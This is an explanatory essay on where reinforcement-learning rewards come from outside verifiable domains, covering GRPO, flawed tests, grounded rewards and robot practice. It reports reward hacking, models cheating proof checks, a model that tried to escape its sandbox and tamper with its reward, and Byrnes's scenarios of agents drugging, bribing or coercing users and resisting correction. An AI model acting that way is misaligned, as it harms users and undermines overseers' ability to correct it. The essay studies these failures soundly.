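# Where rewards come from when agents learn outside verifiable domains

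## What is a reward, and why do mathematics, code and games supply one so easily?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, something scores it, and the training procedure makes behaviour like the high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the score the reward. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reinforcement learning has brought its largest gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an attempt exactly and with very little computation. Such fields are called verifiable domains.

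Most work lies outside verifiable domains such as mathematics, code and games. No program can check a business plan, and nobody can look up the best treatment for a particular patient in time to score thousands of attempts at choosing one. For a model to learn such work by trial and error, the reward has to come from somewhere else: measurements of an environment, the verdicts of other models, the reactions of users, later events in the world, contests between agents, or signals that the model produces itself. The faults of these sources are easiest to see by comparison with domains where rewards are easy to obtain, though even those rewards are less perfect than people assume.

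### Trial and error against imitation

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) begins with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment it reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The rule that turns a temperature into an action is called the policy. At first the policy is roughly random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the actions that lead to reward become more frequent, until the thermostat has learned to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, without anyone programming that rule.

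With a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every answer it might give. Unlike the thermostat, the model starts with prior training. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text (a token) across a huge body of human writing, and then train it on sample answers to sample questions. Both stages teach the model a great deal, but they train it only to imitate the text it is shown. Lambert notes that a model fresh from the first stage may follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, which is a plausible continuation of the text but doesn't answer the question.

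The sample answers fix that, but they leave a more basic limit. A model that copies human reasoning can do no better than its human examples, and it never explores approaches that people do not take. To escape this limit, DeepSeek-AI trained a model called R1-Zero without any worked solutions, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The reward depended on whether the final answer was right, with a minor component for formatting. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant. However, it mixed English and Chinese within a single answer and remained weak at writing and open-ended questions, for which the training gave no reward.

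### A fitted reward and a computed one

Language models get their rewards in two standard ways. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices: a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

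P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without human input. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts to fit its reward model and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. The comparisons can also come from a model. For the helpfulness part of R1, DeepSeek-AI had one of its earlier models judge each pair four times, with the answers in shuffled order, because such judgements tend to favour answers in one position.

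The newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with an ordinary program. For a mathematics problem, the model puts its final answer in a marked box and the program compares it with the known answer. For a programming problem, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that the same answer always gets the same score and that there is no second model to run.

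### One update, with numbers

DeepSeek-AI used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to update R1 from rewards of one or zero. The method first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The algorithm it replaced needed an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead has the policy answer the same question several times and uses the group's average reward as the estimate.

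Suppose the policy answers one problem four times and the checker returns 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 too. Each answer then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the tokens of the first and fourth answers somewhat more probable and those of the second and third less probable. A cap limits how much a single update can gain by shifting a probability, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference version of itself. The calculation doesn't locate the mistake in a wrong answer. If a correct answer includes a pointless detour, the tokens in the detour also become more probable.

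A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer in its group. If one answer in a group of four is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the three incorrect answers gets −0.58. In a group of sixteen, the size used for R1, a single correct answer gets +3.87 and each incorrect one gets −0.26.

If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *RePO* (2025) describes this as a common failing of GRPO on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. When a policy solves a problem one time in a hundred, a group of sixteen attempts has an 85% chance of containing no success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares Lambert's title, identifies finding rare successes as the main difficulty in learning from a checker, whereas the main difficulty in fitting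 a reward to human choices is noise. One remedy is to keep changing the questions. In *Arctic-SWE*, a study of training programming agents, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) dropped tasks from one of their runs once the model always solved them or repeatedly failed.

A reward therefore has to distinguish among the policy's own attempts. If a grader correctly fails all sixteen answers, the model learns nothing from them. The scale of the scores has no effect, so marks of 61, 60, 60 and 61 give exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. This is convenient when the one-point gap reflects a real difference between answers, but when the gap is only noise in the grading, the update gives it as much weight as the difference between right and wrong.

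### What a good source of reward looks like

Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a task is easy to train on to the extent that people agree on what a good solution is, each solution can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that, to practise, the learner must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. These conditions, together with the arithmetic of GRPO and the danger that the learner will game the reward, suggest six properties.

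- Correct: better work gets the higher score.
- Cheap: R1-Zero's training consumed over five million scored answers, so even a few cents per score would have cost more than the roughly $200,000 of computing in the run.
- Fast: the score arrives before the policy has changed so much that the lesson is stale.
- Discriminating: the attempts that the current policy actually makes get different scores.
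- Hard to game: the score cannot rise much unless the work improves.
- Available for new tasks without limit: a model that has mastered its questions needs harder ones, each with its own means of scoring.

Many tasks have only one or two of these. Wei's example is a new diet. Anyone can propose one in a sentence, but testing it would take years.

Games come closest to having all six. The rules determine the winner, a computer can apply them instantly, and every new game is a new task. But a win or loss provides only a single number at the end of a long series of moves.

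Mathematics with known answers is nearly as good, though supplying the reward takes more work than it seems to, since somebody had to solve each problem and write the answer key. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, observe that most such training relies on short answers that a program can match, which excludes proofs written in ordinary prose. Part of mathematics therefore lies outside the verifiable domain.

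A proof checker needs no answer key, so a model can use one to practise on theorems that nobody has proved. In Lean, the most prominent proof checker, a mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a core program called the kernel checks every step. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) attributes Lean's reliability to this kernel, which is small enough for people to audit.

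In 2026, exact checking made it possible to search for flaws in the proof checker Lean itself. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes how adversarial testing by AI found three soundness flaws, which Lean's developers have since fixed. An OpenAI agent used one of them to build two separate proofs of "False", a contradiction from which any theorem follows. This kind of search suits trial and error unusually well because an accepted proof of a contradiction is complete evidence of a bug, and no expert has to judge it.

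Code supplies a reward easily because tests can check it. In the standard setup, the model tries to fix a real bug from a software project. Its patch is scored with tests that fail on the buggy program and should pass on a correct one, along with older tests that must still pass. Finding enough questions with checkable answers is less of a worry than it was. *ReSyn* (2026) describes how to generate new questions automatically, each paired with a program that checks answers to it.

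### Where exact checks fall short

The score used in training is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality the developers want. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy without raising that quality. DeepSeek-AI saw this when training R1 with a helpfulness reward model. The reward rose as training continued, while R1's results in programming contests fell. Because of this risk, the company had already avoided learned reward models for mathematics and code, and it used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

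A program that checks answers can't be swayed by flattery, but it is still a proxy for correctness. How good it is depends a lot on who wrote the tests and why. Organizers of programming contests write tests to catch wrong solutions. Reviewers for *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 repaired contest-style programs that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and rejected only four.

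In ordinary software projects, by contrast, the tests usually come from a programmer who already has the fix and wants to make sure that the fault does not return. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 training tasks that had passed the usual validation and found that a plausible but wrong patch still earned full reward on 5,351 of them, nearly a third. They then strengthened the tests on 4,889 of these tasks and trained the same model twice, once with each version. It solved 59.1% of a separate benchmark after 200 steps with the stronger tests, but never got past 55.5% with the original ones, even after 350 steps. During training, however, the model appeared to master 41% of its tasks under the original tests and only 29% under the stronger ones. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single run each, but this one changed only the reward, and it suggests that a good part of the apparent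 mastery was false.

Tests also reject correct solutions. OpenAI commissioned an audit of 138 problems from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not reliably solve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests call a function by the name "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. An agent training on such a problem either receives zero reward on every attempt and learns nothing, or is rewarded for guessing the name. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

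Sometimes the agent's environment leaks the answer, because a project's stored history often contains the fix that the agent is supposed to work out. In 60 trials by Liu and colleagues, an agent with access to the history and the internet took such shortcuts 19 times, which raised its apparent success rate from 50% to 65%.

Better tests are the obvious solution, but they are hard to write. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write test suites that would expose the fault, accept correct patches and reject wrong ones. The best configuration did all three on 9.21% of 619 tasks.

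Formal proof has a narrower version of the same trouble. The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement says what the mathematician meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five collections of formal problems and their variants and found nearly 400 defects that a machine could confirm, including false theorems and theorems with contradictory assumptions. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a subtraction in the wrong place can change a problem without anyone noticing. Models can learn to exploit such gaps during training. The reward for one model, described in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), checked the proof's syntax and whether the theorem's definition had stayed the same, but the model could still edit the definitions and commands around it, and it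 learned to cheat that way. After its developers fixed the reward and resumed training from step 80, the cheating largely stopped.

The developers could make that repair because the goal was exact, which let them say precisely what counted as cheating. Outside verifiable domains, developers often can't do this. Below is a rough scoring of the candidate reward sources for those domains, with exact checkers at the top for comparison. "Good" is always the desirable end of the scale, so a source that is good on "fast" returns its scores quickly.

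| Source of reward | Correct | Cheap | Fast | Discriminating | Hard to game | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checkers (proofs, tests, game rules) | good | good | good | fair | fair to good | good, but only in verifiable domains |
| Measurements of an environment (running time, a lab reading) | good for what they measure | varies | varies | good | fair | fair |
| Model judges, often with a list of criteria | fair | good | good | fair | poor | good |
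| Users' reactions | fair | good | fair | fair | poor | fair |
| Real-world outcomes (did the forecast event happen?) | good, but with luck mixed in | fair | poor | fair | good | fair |
| Contests between agents | fair | good | good | good | fair | good |
| The model's own signals (agreement among its answers) | poor to fair | good | good | fair | poor | good |

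## What would it mean to reward an agent by consequences instead of human opinion?

A reward can be based on someone's opinion of an attempt or on the attempt's results. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents must learn mainly from results to go beyond what people already know. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. Their essay, a preprint of a book chapter, contains no new experiments. They also sketch a way to steer rewards based on results toward whatever a user wants.

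### Why opinion might not be enough

Silver and Sutton think developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. That data also doesn't include discoveries nobody has made yet. An agent that acts and observes the results produces its own data, which can improve as the agent does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

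Outside verifiable domains, an agent's score has usually come from human opinion. An expert rates an action before anyone knows what it leads to, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. Suppose a doctor rates two treatment plans for the same patient, giving the familiar one 8 and the unfamiliar one 3. Under GRPO, the familiar plan gets an advantage of +1 and the unfamiliar one −1, so the policy proposes plans like the unfamiliar one less often. Training can't reveal whether that plan would have worked better, because no patient ever receives the treatment.

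Silver and Sutton conclude that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance. That is probably too strong, since a doctor may well recognise a good plan without being able to invent it. But the argument holds for strategies that work even though they look wrong to experts, which are the ones Silver and Sutton most want agents to find.

The proposed remedy is a grounded reward, computed from what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant's reward could come from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor's from exam results, and a global warming agent's from carbon dioxide measurements. The essay lists more than twenty other candidates, including profit, crop yields, "likes" and energy consumption, to show that such signals are plentiful.

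Not everything on the list is a measurement. A meter can read energy consumption, but someone has to define "success" before it can be measured. Another example is the strength of a new material as computed by a simulator. That number is a prediction from human theory, and an agent could exploit the simulator's errors without making a stronger material.

The evidence so far also covers less than the proposal does. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing agents had precisely defined rewards and never moved on to open-ended problems. The abstract for *The Era of Experience*, a talk Silver (2025) gave later that year, offers three examples: AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi; AlphaProof; and DiscoRL, which discovered new reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero and AlphaProof both had an exact checker, so they show how far trial and error can go once someone has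 solved the problem of reward.

### Judging the recipe and tasting the cake

Grounded rewards can come from people, provided they have experienced the result of the agent's action. An expert who approves of a cake recipe after reading it is making a prejudgement. If somebody eats the cake and reports that it was tasty, the report is a consequence of the agent's action, as much as a thermometer reading would be. Silver and Sutton give similar examples, such as how tired a user feels after exercising and how much a headache hurts.

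By this test, much user feedback is prejudgement. A user who gives medical advice a thumbs-up right after reading it is judging a plan, and with less knowledge than a doctor. If the same user reports a month later that the headaches have stopped, that feedback is grounded. When a listener is amused by a joke, the amusement is both a judgement of the joke and its intended result.

By this test, a reward can be verifiable without being grounded. Running a program to see whether it crashes is grounded. A program can also check answers against a key with perfect consistency, but if experts wrote the key, the agent learns to reproduce their mistakes along with their knowledge. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on expert answers from a thousand years ago, which might have explained physical problems in theistic terms.

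One advantage of prejudgement is that an expert can reject a dangerous treatment before a patient takes it, whereas a reward based on consequences requires somebody to take it. An opinion is also available immediately. Silver and Sutton note that drug trials can't finish overnight, and they suggest that such delays might slow runaway self-improvement, but the same delays are a serious drawback for anyone trying to train an agent.

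In a 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*), Sutton explained how temporal difference learning lets an agent learn before the final result arrives. Patel's example was a startup that pays off after ten years. The agent learns a value function, which is a running forecast of its eventual reward, and a rise in the forecast acts as an immediate reward for the step that caused it. If signing a customer raises the estimated chance of success from 5% to 8%, the agent gets credit for three percentage points straight away.

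Rewarding an agent by consequences works well in chess, where it can finish millions of games and correct its forecasts after each one. If a company takes ten years to succeed or fail, the agent gets only one final correction in that decade. Until then, it learns from its own estimate of the consequences, which is also a kind of prejudgement, although later results can correct it.

### Steering by measurements

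Few people want an agent that maximises only step counts or profit. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a reward with two levels. At the lower level, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, selects and combines the measured signals that suit the user's goal, and returns a single number, which the agent learns to increase. At the upper level, the user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the network. They hope a little human feedback can direct a lot of learning. For example, an agent learning from three months of daily fitness tracker readings might need only three monthly reports from the user.

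Rewarding an agent by consequences assumes that one number can express a goal. Sutton has long defended this idea as the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Even if the hypothesis is true, it guarantees only that a suitable number exists, and someone still has to find it.

Silver and Sutton use the goal "improve my fitness" as an example, without giving a formula. Suppose the user starts with a resting heart rate of 70 beats per minute, 6.5 hours of sleep a night and 5,000 steps a day. The network gives 1 point for each beat below 70, 4 points for each extra hour of sleep and 1 point for each extra thousand steps:

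reward = 1 × (70 − heart rate) + 4 × (sleep − 6.5) + 1 × (steps − 5,000) / 1,000

Three invented plans then score as follows. The last column shows their scores after the user has complained about a sore knee and the network has cut the weight on steps from 1 to 0.2.

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep (hours) | Steps a day | First score | Score after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk walks and an earlier bedtime | 66 | 7.0 | 8,000 | 9 | 6.6 |
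| Very long walks on a bad knee | 68 | 6.5 | 18,000 | 15 | 4.6 |
| A drug that slows the heart | 58 | 6.5 | 5,000 | 12 | 12 |

With the first weights, the agent gets the most reward by sending the user on walks that damage the knee, because none of the three signals records pain. The user notices and complains, and the weights change as intended. But the highest-scoring plan is now to put the user on a beta blocker, a common heart drug that lowers the resting heart rate without making anyone fitter. If the user has no side effects and likes seeing the lower number, their feedback won't change the weights again. The upper level can correct only the faults that the user notices and attributes to the agent.

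Human opinion therefore still influences the reward in several ways. People decide which sensors to install and which signals the network may use. The network's first guess at the weights most likely comes from human ideas about what fitness is. The user's satisfaction is also the overriding goal. Silver and Sutton accept this last point in a footnote, where they say that one can regard grounded human feedback as the agent's single overall reward and the measured signals as a means of maximising it.

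If the reward is the user's reported satisfaction, the scheme is still reinforcement learning from human feedback, with feedback that is rarer and better timed. That would be an improvement for tasks like baking a cake or treating a headache, where the user soon knows the result. It helps less with long projects. A student who reports being satisfied after one month of a five-year Spanish course is mostly predicting how it will turn out. An agent can also pursue satisfaction at the user's expense, for instance by flattery.

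### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future agents will learn mainly by reinforcement, but denies that their scheme could make such agents safe. An agent rewarded for the steps a wearable tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it is rewarded for the user's sleep, it could drug the user. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could amass money and bribe the examiner. If the user's feedback is part of the reward, the agent could force the user to give good feedback.

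Byrnes thinks the second level doesn't help. Byrnes tentatively reads the essay as saying that the upper level chooses weights for perhaps a hundred signals. If every possible set of weights would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing among them won't prevent that.

The argument here depends mostly on the word "every". In the fitness example, new weights did stop the harmful walks. Byrnes expects developers to be able to keep making this kind of repair for quite a while by running an agent, seeing what it does wrong, changing the reward and trying again. This approach runs into trouble when an agent is good enough at planning to treat the repair as another obstacle.

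The invented scores show why that could happen. By the first weights, the long walks are worth 15 points and the drug 12. A complaint from the user would change the weights and make the agent switch from the walks to the drug, so an agent that evaluates its plans by the first weights does better if it talks the user out of complaining. Making satisfaction the overall reward, as the footnote suggests, removes this reason to resist new weights. But the agent then gains from any method of getting a favourable report, including pressure and deception.

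In their essay, Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward over time, so that signs of human concern would change an agent's goal before it turned the Earth into paperclips. They also say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver makes the same case and adds that getting it right will take an enormous amount of research. Neither the essay nor the quoted remarks explain what would keep a capable agent from interfering with the correction.

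In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that failures of this kind will return in future agents because their reward functions will be written in code. Developers could instead write the goal in ordinary language, so that it covers "without hurting the user" as well as the step count, and have a language model judge whether the agent complied. That would probably catch the paint shaker, but the reward would again depend on a judge's opinion.

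Byrnes also notes that another group at DeepMind, working on a training method called MONA, sees effective strategies that people don't understand as a danger. Silver and Sutton see them as the main attraction. Both views make sense, because an expert who rejects every unfamiliar plan will block some better treatments as well as some ways of cheating, and removing the expert lets both through.

People disagree about how soon this will matter. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers will have to solve most reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable agents. Another expected the fixes to work in every case developers test but fail in more extreme ones. Small examples like the fitness agent can't settle this, because the disagreement is about agents much more capable than those people have fixed so far.

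### What a single number leaves out

Another objection is that an agent can learn only a little from each reward. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and if the agent passes one time in a hundred, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post broadly sympathetic to Silver and Sutton, compares a failed software test with the error message that comes with it and with a colleague's explanation of the mistake. From the failed test, a programmer learns that something is wrong. The programmer may also learn where the fault is from the message, and a rule for preventing the next mistake from the colleague. Most of this information is lost when it is all reduced to a score.

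Sutton had already given a partial answer in the interview with Patel: "We don't just learn from the reward. We learn from all the data." In Sutton's design, the agent also uses everything it observes to learn a model of the world that predicts what will happen after each action. The reward is a small but crucial part of that model. The agent can therefore learn how programs fail from an error message, and it needs the reward only to judge which outcomes are better.

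This is a good answer for the agents that Sutton wants to build, but a weaker one for language models trained with GRPO. These models can read an error message and use it later in the same attempt, but GRPO updates them using only the score.

The blog post also points out that the essay never explains which observations should become rewards, or which signal should take priority when two conflict. This complaint is harder to answer. In the fitness example, somebody has to decide how many extra steps are worth an hour of sleep, even with a better model of the world.

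Sutton's later work lets the agent decide more, but not its own reward. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (Hu 胡, 2026), a Chinese report of a talk in July 2026, describes an architecture Sutton now proposes called OaK, in which the agent sets its own subproblems and learns a skill for solving each one. Sutton said that nobody can build it yet. Even in OaK, the agent learns from a reward as well as from its actions and observations. When Patel asked what a general agent's reward should be, Sutton replied that the reward function is arbitrary: winning for a chess player, perhaps nuts for a squirrel, and pleasure and the avoidance of pain for animals in general. Sutton would add a component for coming to understand the environment better. Someone still has to choose the reward for an agent acting as a doctor or a business planner.

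## Which rewards can be measured directly in an environment?

When an agent's job is to change something, a program or an instrument can often detect whether the change happened. A program can check whether an expense claim is in the accounting system, and an instrument can measure how much product a chemical reaction yields. These measurements are the simplest grounded rewards. They still require people to make several decisions, and some measurements are too slow or too dangerous to collect by trial and error.

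### From a reading to a reward

Suppose an agent has to file an expense claim for an €84 train ticket. The developers have a program check the accounting system's database, because the agent's own report that it has finished isn't proof, and even a page that displays "claim submitted" could be wrong. They define success as a claim that exists, with the right amount and the receipt attached. They also decide when to check. Checking straight after the last click might miss a record that takes a moment to save, while waiting a month could confirm that the employee got the money, but the agent's policy would have changed many times by then.

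The definition covers only what somebody thought to include. An agent that files the claim and deletes a colleague's would pass.

The developers also have to work out which of the agent's forty clicks deserve the credit, since GRPO with a single check at the end treats them all alike. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which deals with practice websites for agents, splits the goal into conditions that a program can check after each step:

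progress = weight of the conditions met so far / weight of all the conditions

Suppose opening the right form, entering the right amount and attaching the receipt each have a weight of 1, and saving the claim has a weight of 2. An agent that completes the first three steps scores 3/5, or 0.6, for progress. Four failed attempts might score 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, whereas the final check alone would give them all zero. The full reward also adds a bonus for finishing and subtracts a penalty for actions the website rejects and a small penalty for each step. The policy is not given the list of conditions.

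Rewarding progress can teach an agent to go in loops instead of finishing the task. A sample design in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reward of 0.1 for each page that brings the agent closer to its goal and subtracts 0.01 per action. An agent that steps away from the goal and back again would gain 0.08 each time, so thirteen loops would add up to more than a reward of 1 for finishing the task. The guide also describes the standard fix, which is to reward the change in progress, so that a step back loses as much as the step forward gained. Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to the progress at the end minus the progress at the start, so loops add nothing.

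### Websites with a database behind them

Office and web software is well suited to direct measurement if the developers control the site. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), agents practise on clones of real websites. After each attempt, a program written for that task queries the clone's database and returns the reward, without a model as judge. The researchers then fine-tune the agent on attempts selected by reward and keep adding new tasks. The reward is available as soon as the attempt ends, each trial requires only computing, and a wrong click harms nobody.

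Developers can't query the database of a website they don't control. *OpenWebRL* (2026), a method for training agents to use the open web, therefore bases its reward on both fixed rules and a model judge. The rules can check little more than form. They give a negative reward to attempts that end in malformed output and a judge score of zero to attempts with no final answer. The judge decides whether the remaining attempts succeeded.

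Checks are also hard to maintain when a company has many of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze of about a month, in April 2026, on changes to the environments where the company trains its Claude models. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

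Bad checks can waste training, and they can also lead a model to misbehave in other settings. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In later tests, the model tried to escape its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, misbehaved less. Another language model simulated the response to every action, so none of the attacks reached a real system.

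### Simulators and their errors

A physical or chemical simulator calculates what would happen, so an agent can test a thousand alloys without making them. The reward might be each alloy's predicted strength, a signal on Silver and Sutton's list. An agent can raise this reward by exploiting the simulator's errors.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the real strengths of the candidates vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the simulator's errors are independent of strength and just as large. If both follow the usual bell curve, the best-scoring candidate's real lead over the average is, in expectation, half of its predicted lead:

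real lead = predicted lead × 10² / (10² + 10²)

| Candidates tested in the simulator | Winner's predicted lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 11 |
| 100 | 35 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 |

More searching still finds stronger alloys, so an imperfect simulator can be well worth using. But the gap between the chosen alloy's simulated and real strength also grows, from 11 units to 23. These errors are random, and consistent errors are worse. If the simulator always overrates one family of alloys, a trained policy can learn to propose that family every time. Developers can reduce the problem by physically testing some of the top-scoring alloys and correcting the simulator, or by varying its settings during training so that no single error is consistently rewarded.

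### Pages and people that a language model invents

A language model can stand in for a shopping site because it can guess reasonably well what the site will display after a click, even though no equation predicts this. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains a web agent on a model's predictions of the page that would follow each action. The training updates the agent's weights.

Results on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, suggest that a useful amount of the practice carries over. The DynaWeb agent scored 38.7%, compared with 32.6% for an agent trained with WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method, and 31.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. A Llama model of the same size without web training scored 2.4%. The gains varied by site. DynaWeb scored 43.8% on Amazon, compared with WebRL's 20.9%, but it did worse than WebRL on GitHub, with 11.2% to 18.4%, and no agent in the comparison reached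 10% on Google Search. The average can therefore hide sites where the practice hardly helped. Live scores also don't measure how much of the improvement seen in practice was lost on real pages.

Language models can also simulate the people an agent deals with, such as a customer who wants a refund. A program can still check at the end whether the agent recorded the right refund, so this part of the reward stays exact, but the simulated customer's behaviour is a guess. Real customers misremember their order number, change their minds or give up. If the simulated ones patiently answer every question, the agent may learn to ask ten questions when a real customer would leave after three. The final check can't detect this, because every simulated customer stays until the end.

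### Laboratories that run the experiment

An automated laboratory gets rid of the simulator's errors by doing the experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the usual cycle: the system represents what is known so far, selects an experiment, has the equipment carry it out and updates its model with the result. Since each experiment uses up time and materials, the choice matters a lot. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes it as a score for each possible experiment:

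score = expected usefulness + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

People set the weights η, λ and κ. With a high η, the laboratory runs the most informative experiments, even if the product is likely to be poor. A high κ keeps it away from reactions that might explode.

Measured results can still mislead. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic materials, used machine learning to interpret its measurements, and a dispute followed over what it had made. A laboratory has to infer which compound it made from measurements of the powder, and identifying the compound correctly doesn't show that it is new. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* concludes that such laboratories need independent replication and checks on both the identity and the novelty of their compounds. If an agent is rewarded for making the target material, the software that identifies the material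 helps determine the reward, and the agent could earn reward from the software's mistakes.

The best-known laboratory agents don't learn by changing their weights. Coscientist, an early example, connected GPT-4 to a literature search, code and laboratory equipment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes how it was tested on six tasks, including optimising reactions that use a palladium catalyst to join two molecules. GPT-4 used the results to plan, but its weights stayed the same. *LabEvolver* (2026) turns records of past trials into written notes on skills, strategy and safety that the agent can consult next time, but the agent's weights don't change either.

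Learning from written notes may be sensible when trials are scarce, because notes keep details that a score leaves out. However, the lessons help only systems that have the notes. Questions about the experiments also can't safely replace the experiments themselves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* cites a 2025 study in which agents that could answer questions about the field weren't reliably able to do the laboratory work.

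### Robots that practise on the job

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, updated the weights of a model that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs arm movements. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let it practise making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

Each time step subtracts 1 point, a successful ending adds nothing and a failure subtracts a large fixed amount, so the fastest success earns the highest total. To assign credit within an attempt, the researchers trained a second network as a value function, like the one in the startup example. For a successful attempt, its correct forecast is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a stretch of movement is the reward during it plus the change in the forecast.

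For example, suppose the network predicts that a robot needs another 100 steps to fold a shirt. Thirty steps later, it predicts 60 more. The advantage is −30 + (−60) − (−100) = +10, because the robot has done 40 steps' worth of work in 30. If the robot had dropped a sleeve and the network predicted 95 more steps, the advantage would be −25. The researchers labelled each movement "better" or "worse" by comparing its advantage with a threshold, trained the policy on all the labelled movements, and then ran it with the label set to "better".

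Sometimes a person took over the controls to correct a mistake. The researchers labelled all these corrections as good, which assumes that the person was always right.

For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections. If every attempt took the full 200 seconds allowed, a round would take about 17 robot-hours, or just over four hours on the four robots. The number of items folded per hour rose by about 50%. For box assembly, they made 960 attempts a round, 360 of them with human help. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. On the hardest tasks, espresso and varied laundry, practice on the robots more than doubled output and roughly halved failures, compared with the same model after demonstrations alone.

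In another test, the researchers counted a T-shirt as folded only if the collar faced up, and they laid it out in a position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The main attraction of this kind of reward, and also its main danger, is that changing the definition of success changes the behaviour, as it did here.

No sensor on these robots measures whether a shirt is well folded. People rated each attempt on several points, and Amin and colleagues combined the ratings to label it a success or failure. The reward reflects the actual outcome because the raters saw the finished result, but rating every attempt still takes a person's time. People also had to reset the scene. The robots mostly explored small variations on what they already did, so the experiment shows that practice made them faster and more reliable,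 but not that they discovered the unfamiliar strategies Silver and Sutton hope for.

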